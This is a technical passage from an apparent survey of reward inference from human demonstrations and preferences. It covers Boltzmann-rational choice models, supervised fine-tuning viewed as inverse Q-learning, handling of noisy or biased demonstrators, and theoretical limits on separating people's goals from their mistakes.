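Beliaev and Pedarsani credit the economic version of the model to R. Duncan Luce's book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Luce's central assumption was that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The noisy-expert model breaks this rule. If a person choosing between two options guesses at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the better one, the odds of choosing the better one are 9 to 1. Adding a useless third option changes the odds between the original two to 13 to 1, because the guesses now spread over three options. Under the Boltzmann formula,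 the odds would stay at 9 to 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the formula from a set of axioms about choice and proves that no other formula satisfies them all.

Luce's rule is less convincing for text, where one answer can have many wordings. Suppose writers split evenly between "Paris" and a longer explanation. If "It's Paris" becomes a third option with the same reward, the rule gives each option a probability of one third. The short answer's total probability rises from one half to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed.

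Economists derive the same formula in a different way, as Zeng and colleagues describe. They assume that a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever option seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the probability of each choice is given by the Boltzmann formula.

Machine learning researchers mostly know it from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had looked for a policy that matched the demonstrators on average in certain features, such as the number of toll roads on a trip. But many policies match the same average. If drivers can take routes with zero, one or two toll roads and use 0.5 on average, all of these policies fit:

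| Share of trips with 0, 1 and 2 toll roads | Average | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750, 0, 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.500, 0.500, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, here the last one, because it adds no preference beyond those needed to match the averages. Under this policy, each extra toll road multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities if a toll road has a reward of −0.83 and $\beta$ is 1, so choosing the most random policy that fits the data is equivalent to assuming a Boltzmann-rational driver. They developed the method for real driving data, which they called "inherently noisy and imperfect". They also used it to infer a driver's destination from part of a route.

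### From choices back to rewards

Suppose 90 per cent of people choose the first of two options. The odds are 9 to 1, and under the Boltzmann formula they equal $\exp(\beta\,\Delta R)$, where $\Delta R$ is the reward gap. Therefore

$$\beta\,\Delta R = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap. People with $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 2.2 behave exactly like people with $\beta = 22$ and a gap of 0.1, so the data can't distinguish careless people with strong preferences from careful people with weak ones. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique only once the reward of some reference option is known.

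Payments can help to fix the scale. In the choice formula of *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), each person's $\beta$ multiplies both their unknown costs and the payments on offer. Since the payments are known, a person's response to a slightly higher one should reveal $\beta$. If two people have the same goals, their choices also reveal the ratio of their $\beta$ values. Someone who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time has twice the $\beta$ of someone who picks it 75 per cent of the time, because $\ln 9$ is twice $\ln 3$.

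The unknown scale of the rewards doesn't change which answer has the highest reward, but it matters if training also penalises moving away from the starting model, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

A more serious problem appears when we apply the formula to the ten writers:

| Answer | Share of writers | Inferred β × reward, with C set to 0 | True reward |
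|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.79 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

B is as good as A, but the model infers a lower reward for B because fewer people chose it, even though that difference reflects taste rather than quality. More data would only make the model more certain of the wrong rewards. With the true rewards, the formula gives A and B equal shares, so the best fit is 0.45 for each and 0.1 for the third option. That fit has a log loss of 0.95, which is worse than the 0.90 for the wrong rewards.

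One way around this is to compare people's choices with a default policy $\pi_0$, which is what they would write out of habit. In Zeng and colleagues' version of the formula, $P(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(\beta R(y))$. If the default shares of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the writers chose A and B 1.2 times as often as the default and C only 0.4 times as often, so A and B now get the same reward and C gets a lower one. But this works only if the default reflects taste and not quality. If habit also makes C rare, the model will underestimate how bad C is.

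Reward models trained on people's preferences between two answers use the same formula, with those two answers as the only options. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach uses one fixed $\beta$ for all the feedback.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reward inference

The final layer of a language model turns scores into probabilities with the same formula as the Boltzmann-rational model, so any language model can describe a Boltzmann-rational writer. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

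A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the reward for choosing token $a$ after text $s$ plus the value of whatever can follow. Li, Vu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and define the value of a text as $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The Boltzmann formula then becomes

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Inverse Q-learning looks for the Q-values that best explain the demonstrations. Let $s_t$ be the text before token $y_t$, in an answer of $n$ tokens. The method maximises the average over the demonstrations of

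$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_1)$$

The sum subtracts the value of every text from $s_2$ to $s_{n+1}$, and the last term subtracts that of $s_1$. The value of the finished answer, $V(s_{n+1})$, is zero because nothing follows it. Pairing each remaining $V(s_t)$ with the Q-value of the token chosen there gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q(s_t,y_t) - V(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

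This is the log loss with its sign reversed. The proof requires that rewards for later tokens count as much as rewards for earlier ones and that nothing penalises large rewards. It also requires that the next text is always the old text plus the chosen token.

The same training run can therefore be described as copying a writer or as inferring what the writer values, even though every demonstrated token received the same credit in the comparison with reinforcement learning. The difference is in what the developer does next. Using the fine-tuned model directly copies the ten writers and gives an expected reward of 0.9. Maximising the inferred reward raises the expected reward to 1, but the model then always answers A and never B. If the developer adds an entropy bonus of the strength the theory assumes, maximising the inferred reward produces the fine-tuned model again.

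Li, Vu and colleagues turn the inferred reward into a training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE:

1. Fine-tune a base model on demonstrations, and save a copy halfway through.
2. Let the fine-tuned model write new answers to the same prompts.
3. Reward each token by the logarithm of its probability under the fully fine-tuned model, minus the same quantity for the halfway copy.
4. Adjust the model so that tokens followed by high total rewards become more likely.

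Subtracting the halfway copy's value corrects a bias towards short answers. Log probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers an answer's total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token answer scores −1.1 and a 20-token answer scores −4.5.

The researchers tested the method on four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations from a public dataset whose answers came from other language models. GPT-4o chose the new method's answers over those of plain SFT 55 to 67 per cent of the time on three sets of instructions. Without the halfway copy, it chose them only 40 to 51 per cent of the time.

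This weakens the experiment's support for the theory. The proof concerns the fine-tuned model's own log probabilities, and using those alone as rewards usually made the model worse. The successful reward measures what changed during the second half of SFT, so the method may work by pushing the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it. Still, the token rewards contained useful information. In a wage calculation, the researchers changed a correct overtime rate of 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a noticeably low reward.

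### Training a separate reward model

Other researchers train a reward model on demonstrations explicitly. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for a reward $R_\phi$ whose best policy makes the demonstrations as likely as possible:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi_\phi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_\phi(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

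Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. This is the Boltzmann model with the starting model as the default policy and $\beta = 1/\tau$. Their first algorithm, RFT, alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt.
2. The reward model changes to give the demonstrated answer a higher score and the model's answer a lower one.
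3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers with high scores.

Reward learning can give a different result from SFT. For example, a model starts with a probability of one third for each of three answers, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and $2\tau$, reward learning raises its probability only to 79 per cent and leaves about 11 per cent for each of the others.

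But this difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without a limit, any policy that gives every answer some probability is the best policy for the reward $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The two objectives then have the same solution, and with unlimited data from the ten writers both give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To improve on SFT, reward learning needs some restriction, such as a reward model that can't fit all the noise in the data.

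The second algorithm, IRFT, uses $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, so it needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of demonstrated answers and lowers the probability of the model's own answers. SPIN, an earlier method, is the special case in which the model generates all its answers once, before training begins, whereas IRFT regenerates them more often.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to a separate reward model and updated it over several rounds. The table compares the methods on their average score across six knowledge and reasoning tests, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10. The IRFT figures come from the best of several settings.

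| Starting model and test | Before | SPIN, second round | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, six tests | 37.27 | 37.18 | 37.69 (IRFT) |
| 7 billion, six tests | 59.48 | 61.02 | 61.03 (IRFT) |
| 7 billion, six tests | 60.03 | 59.84 | 62.76 (separate reward model) |
| 7 billion, MT-Bench | 5.37 | 3.29 | 6.60 (separate reward model) |

IRFT's gains were small, and on the larger model it hardly differed from SPIN. Training a separate reward model worked better, and its second round improved on the first, whereas SPIN's MT-Bench score fell from 6.16 to 3.29 between rounds.

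In another experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 summaries by a model with 6.9 billion parameters to train a model with 1 billion. After SFT, GPT-4 preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger one's 24 per cent of the time. Reward learning made better use of the demonstrations and raised this to 33 per cent, but GPT-4 still preferred the larger model's summaries two times out of three.

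On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the learned reward's accuracy rose from 37 to 80 per cent on ordinary chat but fell from 62 to 49 per cent on safety questions. The dialogue dataset probably contained too few examples of when to refuse for the reward model to learn this.

Both projects assume that a demonstrated answer is always better than the model's own. This is safe when the model is weak, but once it writes better than some of its demonstrators, training will penalise its good answers. Both projects therefore reintroduce a weaker form of the optimal-demonstrator assumption that the Boltzmann formula had relaxed.

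A developer could detect some of these problems by inspecting the reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) builds the reward from a small set of interpretable features of the whole answer. A simple classifier learns which features separate the demonstrations from the model's own answers. If the reward depended mostly on length, for example, a developer could see that and remove the feature. Using this reward to choose among several answers, or for reinforcement learning, improved both base models and models that had already gone through SFT.

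### Demonstrators with different goals

The methods so far treat all the demonstrations as the work of one person. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then earns only the average of the demonstrators' rewards, as an exact copy of a group does. Their own method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator $i$ a precision $\beta_i$ and a bias $\epsilon_i$. For a single choice, the model is

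$$P_i(y) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta_i\,(R(y) + \epsilon_i(y))\big)$$

A writer who knows what makes a good answer but often makes mistakes has low precision, while one who firmly believes that longer answers are better has a bias towards length and perhaps high precision.

Training estimates the shared reward, the biases and the precisions together. The shared reward moves towards explaining everyone's behaviour, and people with a high $\beta_i$ influence it more. The solution isn't unique, because a shared reward of zero would fit perfectly if each person's bias explained all of their behaviour. To prevent this, the practical version penalises large biases.

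The improvement over standard methods was largest when the demonstrators had mistaken goals. In a simulated grid world, where five demonstrators moved between squares with different rewards, IRLEED did 30 per cent better on average than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.34 times the reward of the best demonstrator when it learned from recordings alone. ILEED, which has no bias term, earned 0.84 times the best demonstrator's reward, and standard inverse Q-learning earned 0.81 times.

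Human data was harder to use, and in tests on two Atari games, no method did well with it alone. The data came from recordings of skilled people, and the screenshots had different colours and timing from the simulation. On Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 768 with a simulated expert's data alone and 910 with the human recordings added, while inverse Q-learning scored about 755 in both cases.

Even with the bias term, answer B may get a lower reward than answer A. Suppose that over many similar prompts, six writers prefer A-type answers and three prefer B-type answers just as strongly. The penalty on biases pulls the shared reward towards the average of what the individual writers seem to want, so A gets the higher reward. IRLEED can represent the three writers' different taste, but it does so as a deviation from the true reward.

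### Assuming a value for β or measuring it

Choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and reward, so researchers often leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which sets it to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to measure $\beta$ instead. They gave people a known goal, observed how well people pursued it, and chose the $\beta$ that made this behaviour most likely. They then used that value to infer unknown goals.

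In the grid-world simulations, 20 calibration tasks were enough to fit a $\beta$ that worked about as well as the true one. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the fitted $\beta$ worked much better than the default of 1. Overestimating $\beta$ did far more harm than underestimating it.

An invented example shows why. Suppose an observer isn't sure whether a person prefers the first of two options by a reward gap of 3 or is indifferent. The person really does prefer it and has a $\beta$ of 1, so they choose it about 20 times for every slip. Each choice of the first option is evidence for the preference, and each slip is evidence against it. The table measures this evidence as the difference in log probability between the two explanations:

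| Assumed β | Evidence from a correct choice | Evidence from a slip | Correct choices needed to outweigh a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.26 | −0.34 | 2 |
| 1 | +0.64 | −2.36 | 4 |
| 5 | +0.69 | −14.3 | 21 |

If the observer assumes a $\beta$ of 5, a single mistake outweighs 20 correct choices, so the observer will conclude that the person is indifferent, however much data there is. With an assumed $\beta$ of 0.2, the observer reaches the right conclusion, but more slowly. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices, whatever $\beta$ the observer assumes.

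*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the advice to guess low. In its grid-world tests with few demonstrations, the best results came from assuming a $\beta$ slightly below the true value.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting $\beta$ improved the rewards inferred from the difficult steering task, but made no real difference for the comparisons, where people were close to optimal. The benefit was greatest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

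Guessing low is less safe in that situation, because a system that underestimates how well people compare routes may request too few comparisons. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when they were unreliable. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the person's goal, while a comparison can be limited to two that do. The same may be true of writing, which would support the Llama 2 team's decision to spend less on demonstrations and more on comparisons.

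To estimate $\beta$ for hired writers, a developer would need tasks with a known reward, the simplest being questions with known answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, someone who gets 90 per cent of four-option questions right has a $\beta$ of $\ln 27$, or about 3.3. The same person's $\beta$ may be different for writing essays, just as the people in the study were more reliable at comparing routes than at steering. For open-ended writing, the developer would have to give writers a scoring guide and trust them to follow it instead of their own taste. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, as their method assumes that people can adopt a goal on request.

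A person's reliability can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone whose estimate of the reward gradually approaches the true reward, and points out that the Boltzmann formula doesn't itself describe learning. With a fixed $\beta$, a writer's first attempts count as much as their work after months of practice.

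## What happens when people's mistakes are systematic?

A Boltzmann-rational person picks good options more often than bad ones, so enough data reveals their preferences despite their mistakes. But many mistakes are biased in one direction. For example, people underestimate how long a task will take, or choose a small reward now over a larger one later. More data doesn't cancel out such mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove them when most people share them.

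### A walker who looks only a few steps ahead

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a person walking on a small grid of slippery ice with holes and two prizes. In one example, a short-sighted walker who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the prize at the bottom of the grid and goes there. An observer who assumes that the walker is Boltzmann-rational, and so takes the whole grid into account, concludes that the prize at the top can't be worth much more.

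Suppose, for illustration, that the near prize is worth 1 point and the far prize 4, but the observer thinks the far prize is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational walker would choose the near prize 5 per cent of the time if the far one is worth 4, and 73 per cent of the time if it is worth nothing. Each trip to the near prize multiplies the observer's odds of "worth nothing" over "worth 4" by about 15. After ten trips, the odds are about 760 billion to one in favour of the wrong conclusion.

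An observer who knows that the walker is short-sighted learns nothing about the far prize from these trips, because the walker would have made them in either case. The observer stays at even odds, which is much better than being certain and wrong. Chan and colleagues likewise found in simulations that treating a systematically irrational person as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. The harm from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality.

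### When mistakes are informative

If the observer does know the type of mistake, irrational behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. In another grid example, the far prize is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker detours around a hole to the far prize in both cases, so the observer can't tell whether the near prize is worth anything. A walker who looks just five steps ahead goes to the near prize only if it is worth something.

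Random errors can help for a similar reason. If $\beta$ is known, how often a person errs shows how much better one option is than another, whereas the choices of someone who never errs show only which is better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals it completely.

One study compared eight types of irrationality with rational behaviour in 20 randomly generated environments. For every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one degree of irrationality led to better inferences than rational behaviour, given enough data. These were the most favourable degrees, however, and extreme irrationality often made inference worse.

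In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of 1.39.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Observer's log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.38 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. An observer that narrowed the four rewards down to two would get a log loss of 0.69.

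The model of the mistake doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards. But all these experiments used simulated people, because with real people the researchers would not know the true reward to compare with.

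### Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

A natural next step is to infer the type of mistake from the data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use an example to show why this is difficult. A student starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

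Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $g$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observed policy is then $\pi = g(R)$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't work backwards, because for any reward at all there is a planner that produces the same policy. Three absurd explanations fit everything the student does:

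| How the student chooses | What the student values |
|---|---|
| Acts as observed, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each action actually taken, 0 for any other |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each action actually taken, 0 for any other |

In such cases, scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. The absurd explanations contain little more than that, so they are among the shortest.

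A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. One cited experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Preferring simple explanations also can't rule out a reversed goal. If a planner $g$ with a reward $R$ explains the person's behaviour, so does a planner that tries to get as little as possible of the reward $-R$. Reversing both signs makes the program only slightly longer. An assistant that took $-R$ to be the person's goal would work against what the person wants.

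The proofs that the absurd and reversed explanations are short assume only a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any chosen explanation could be the shortest. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples and by past failures to find a simple one. But the reversed goal is enough to show that simplicity won't solve the problem.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay about this result, compares it with physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no experiment can change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either one. But the choice between two explanations of a person's behavior that make the same predictions matters to someone who wants to act on that person's goals. Suppose every writer on a team pads their answers. They may value length, or they may value clarity and wrongly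 believe that longer answers are clearer. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, but a developer who wanted to give the writers what they value would train the model to write longer answers in the first case and shorter ones in the second.

The replies to this argument accept the theorem and add something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Shah and colleagues propose three specific ones:

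- **Consistent planning:** people plan in the same way across similar tasks.
- **Near-optimality:** people are reasonably good at getting what they want.
- **Known goals:** for some tasks, the observer knows what people are trying to achieve.

Consistent planning is not enough by itself, because a person could pursue the reversed goal consistently. Combining it with either of the others rules out the reversed goal. Known goals seem the most practical for a developer, who could use questions with known answers, as when measuring $\beta$. But Shah and colleagues admit that people's biases probably differ between tasks.

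Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited mental effort, which would restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this is feasible. They also reject its assumption that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters how wrong the model can be before reward inference fails. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about this, largely because they define success differently.

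Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The observer then finds a reward that would produce this policy under an assumed model of how the demonstrator behaves. The model is robust to a mismatch with the demonstrator's actual behavior if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent in the paper's looser sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in its stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

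| Assumed model | Finds the right optimal policies if the demonstrator | Finds the right ranking if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly and takes every optimal action | never does |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes, and exactly the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational, with any $\beta$ |

The optimality model therefore tolerates no mismatch. Even when it is correct, it can't recover the ranking, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how the other options compare. The Boltzmann model tolerates considerable mismatch under the looser definition, since the formula can be wrong as long as the best actions are the most common. Under the stricter definition, only the value of $\beta$ can be wrong.

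The ten writers don't meet even the looser condition, because A is more common than the equally good B. Underrating B is a fairly harmless mistake, but if six of the ten shared a misconception and gave the wrong answer C, the Boltzmann model would rank C as the best answer.

The standard models are also not robust to short-sightedness like the walker's. They all include a discount rate, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate prove that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate, except in trivial environments or when the possible rewards are very restricted.

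This result is less serious than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate's definitions allow no approximation. Suppose a person's discount rate is 0.9, so they choose equally often between 1 point now and 1.11 points one step later. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.95 infers that the later reward is worth 1.05 points. With either discount rate, the true and inferred rewards have different optimal policies, so the observer's model fails the test even though the estimate is off by only 0.06 points. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results, but leave this to later work.

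Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of its parameters $w$. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence from the person's policy to the assumed one.

Their first result covers actions that can take any value in a continuous range. For any dataset, there is a human policy extremely close to the assumed one for which the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

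In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter near 0 or 1 favours numbers near that end. The real person follows the Boltzmann model except that, when the parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times more attracted to numbers in one tiny interval. Suppose the interval is around 0.9 and the only recorded choice is 0.9. The observer infers a parameter near 1, although the most likely value is below 0.001. If the interval is $10^{-13}$ wide, the KL divergence between the person and the model is only about 0.001 nats.

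This case is contrived. The person's policy has a sharp peak at 0.9, but the peak is so narrow that they would choose a number in it less than once in 10,000 tries. Hong and colleagues consider the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

Their second result rules out such peaks. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Writing $\hat w$ for the inferred parameters, $w^*$ for the true ones, $\pi_h$ for the person's policy and $\pi_m$ for the assumed one, they prove

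$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_h\,\|\,\pi_m)\right]$$

where the average on the right is over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the maximum expected error in the reward. The condition seems natural, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task where it fails.

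| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unlimited | A finite set of demonstrations |
| What counts as failure | Any difference in optimal policies or in ranking | A large distance between reward parameters |
| Several rewards fit the data | Harmless if they are equivalent | Excluded by assumption |
| Wrong discount rate | Not tolerated | Limited harm, if the curvature condition holds |

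The guarantee for a wrong discount rate is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true rate of 0.98 and an assumed rate of 0.99, the paper's formula limits the KL divergence to 500 nats. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would never be more than about 1.6 nats from any person's policy. The formula shows that the harm shrinks as the assumed rate gets closer to the true one, but it gives no useful estimate of how large the harm is.

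The experiments are more reassuring. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. They often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate this play and used it as the true human policy. They tried to infer the pad's position using a series of human models, ranging from nearly optimal to exactly human. The estimates improved as the models became more human, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred reward. But the researchers had to infer only a single number, and they obtained their accurate human model by watching people whose goal they already knew.

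### Learning the bias from data

Researchers have tried several ways to improve the model of human behavior, mostly in games and simulations. Of the methods described here, only a 2026 proposal to vary $\beta$ was tested on language models.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the demonstrators had. Their demonstrators were simulated walkers on a grid, some optimal and others short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, each with and without random errors. One version of the method first learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. The other had no known rewards, so it started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained when it used the inferred rewards:

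| Demonstrators | Assumed optimal (%) | Assumed Boltzmann-rational (%) | Bias learned, some rewards known (%) | Bias learned, near-optimal start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Short-sighted, with random errors | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |

Learning the bias helped on average, but for short-sighted walkers without random errors it did no better than assuming they were optimal. Without the near-optimal start, the average in the last column fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. This fits the impossibility argument, because nothing then favoured realistic explanations over reversed ones.

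The network also planned imperfectly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning program obtained 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the version with known rewards obtained 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, at least until such networks improve.

### Habits and learning

The Boltzmann model treats a person's repeated mistakes as unrelated accidents, even when they come from a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. Suppose the Boltzmann model gives the longer route a 10 per cent chance each day. If the reward is fixed, that chance is still 10 per cent on the fifth day.

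Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward. The person in effect picks a way of behaving once and then keeps to it, so each action is evidence about later ones. If one commuter in ten always takes the longer route, seeing someone take it once is enough to predict the next day.

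On recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes and predicted almost as well as a network trained on other people's games.

However, Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the game's reward and left reward inference to future work. When the reward is unknown, it is unclear whether the commuter takes the longer route out of habit or preference. The same is true of a writer who always uses bullet points.

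People who are still learning a task make systematic mistakes too, but these fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer under two assumptions about such people. One is that a learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by copying the learner's latest choice, but can't infer how good the other options are. For example, a learner who always picks the first option may be indifferent between all of them or may value only that one.

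The other assumption is that a Boltzmann-rational learner's reward estimates approach the true values. Early mistakes then matter less over time, and someone who knows $\beta$ can recover the differences between rewards. These results are theoretical. In a simulation, Hong and colleagues used partly trained players as demonstrators in Lunar Lander and found that the reward error again shrank as the players' behaviour approached the assumed model.

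### Lowering β where a bias is likely

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* leaves the Boltzmann formula in place but gives each comparison between two answers its own $\beta$. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $d$ that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(d_0-d))}$$

where $d_0$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With $k = 10$ and $d_0 = 0.5$, a choice with an estimated probability of 0.2 gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with 0.8 gets 0.05.

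A lower $\beta$ weakens a comparison's influence on the reward model. Suppose three people prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. If everyone has the same $\beta$, however low, the initial pushes on the reward model favor the biased answer three to one. With the values above, the pushes are proportional to 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for the biased answer and 0.95 for the correct one.

The researchers trained a reward model on such comparisons and used it to fine-tune two language models with reinforcement learning. The questions covered 29 cognitive biases, and three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. Mistral-7B chose the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before this training. That fell to 1.8 per cent after training with a fixed $\beta$, but rose to 67.6 per cent with a variable one. Qwen3-8B improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with a variable $\beta$.

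The method therefore works on language models, but the researchers simulated the biased preferences by marking the biased answer as preferred. They think the method could also apply to demonstrations, but they didn't test this. If each prompt has only one recorded answer, giving a biased demonstration less weight would reduce its influence, but the model might have no better answer to learn from.

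Much of the benefit comes from the judge's own knowledge. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed $\beta$ for the 21 biases that the judge recognised at least 85 per cent of the time, but at most 1 point higher for the four that it recognised at close to chance. The judge in effect supplies the normative assumption about which choices are mistakes. If it shares a bias with the annotators, it will give less weight to the few people who avoided that bias.
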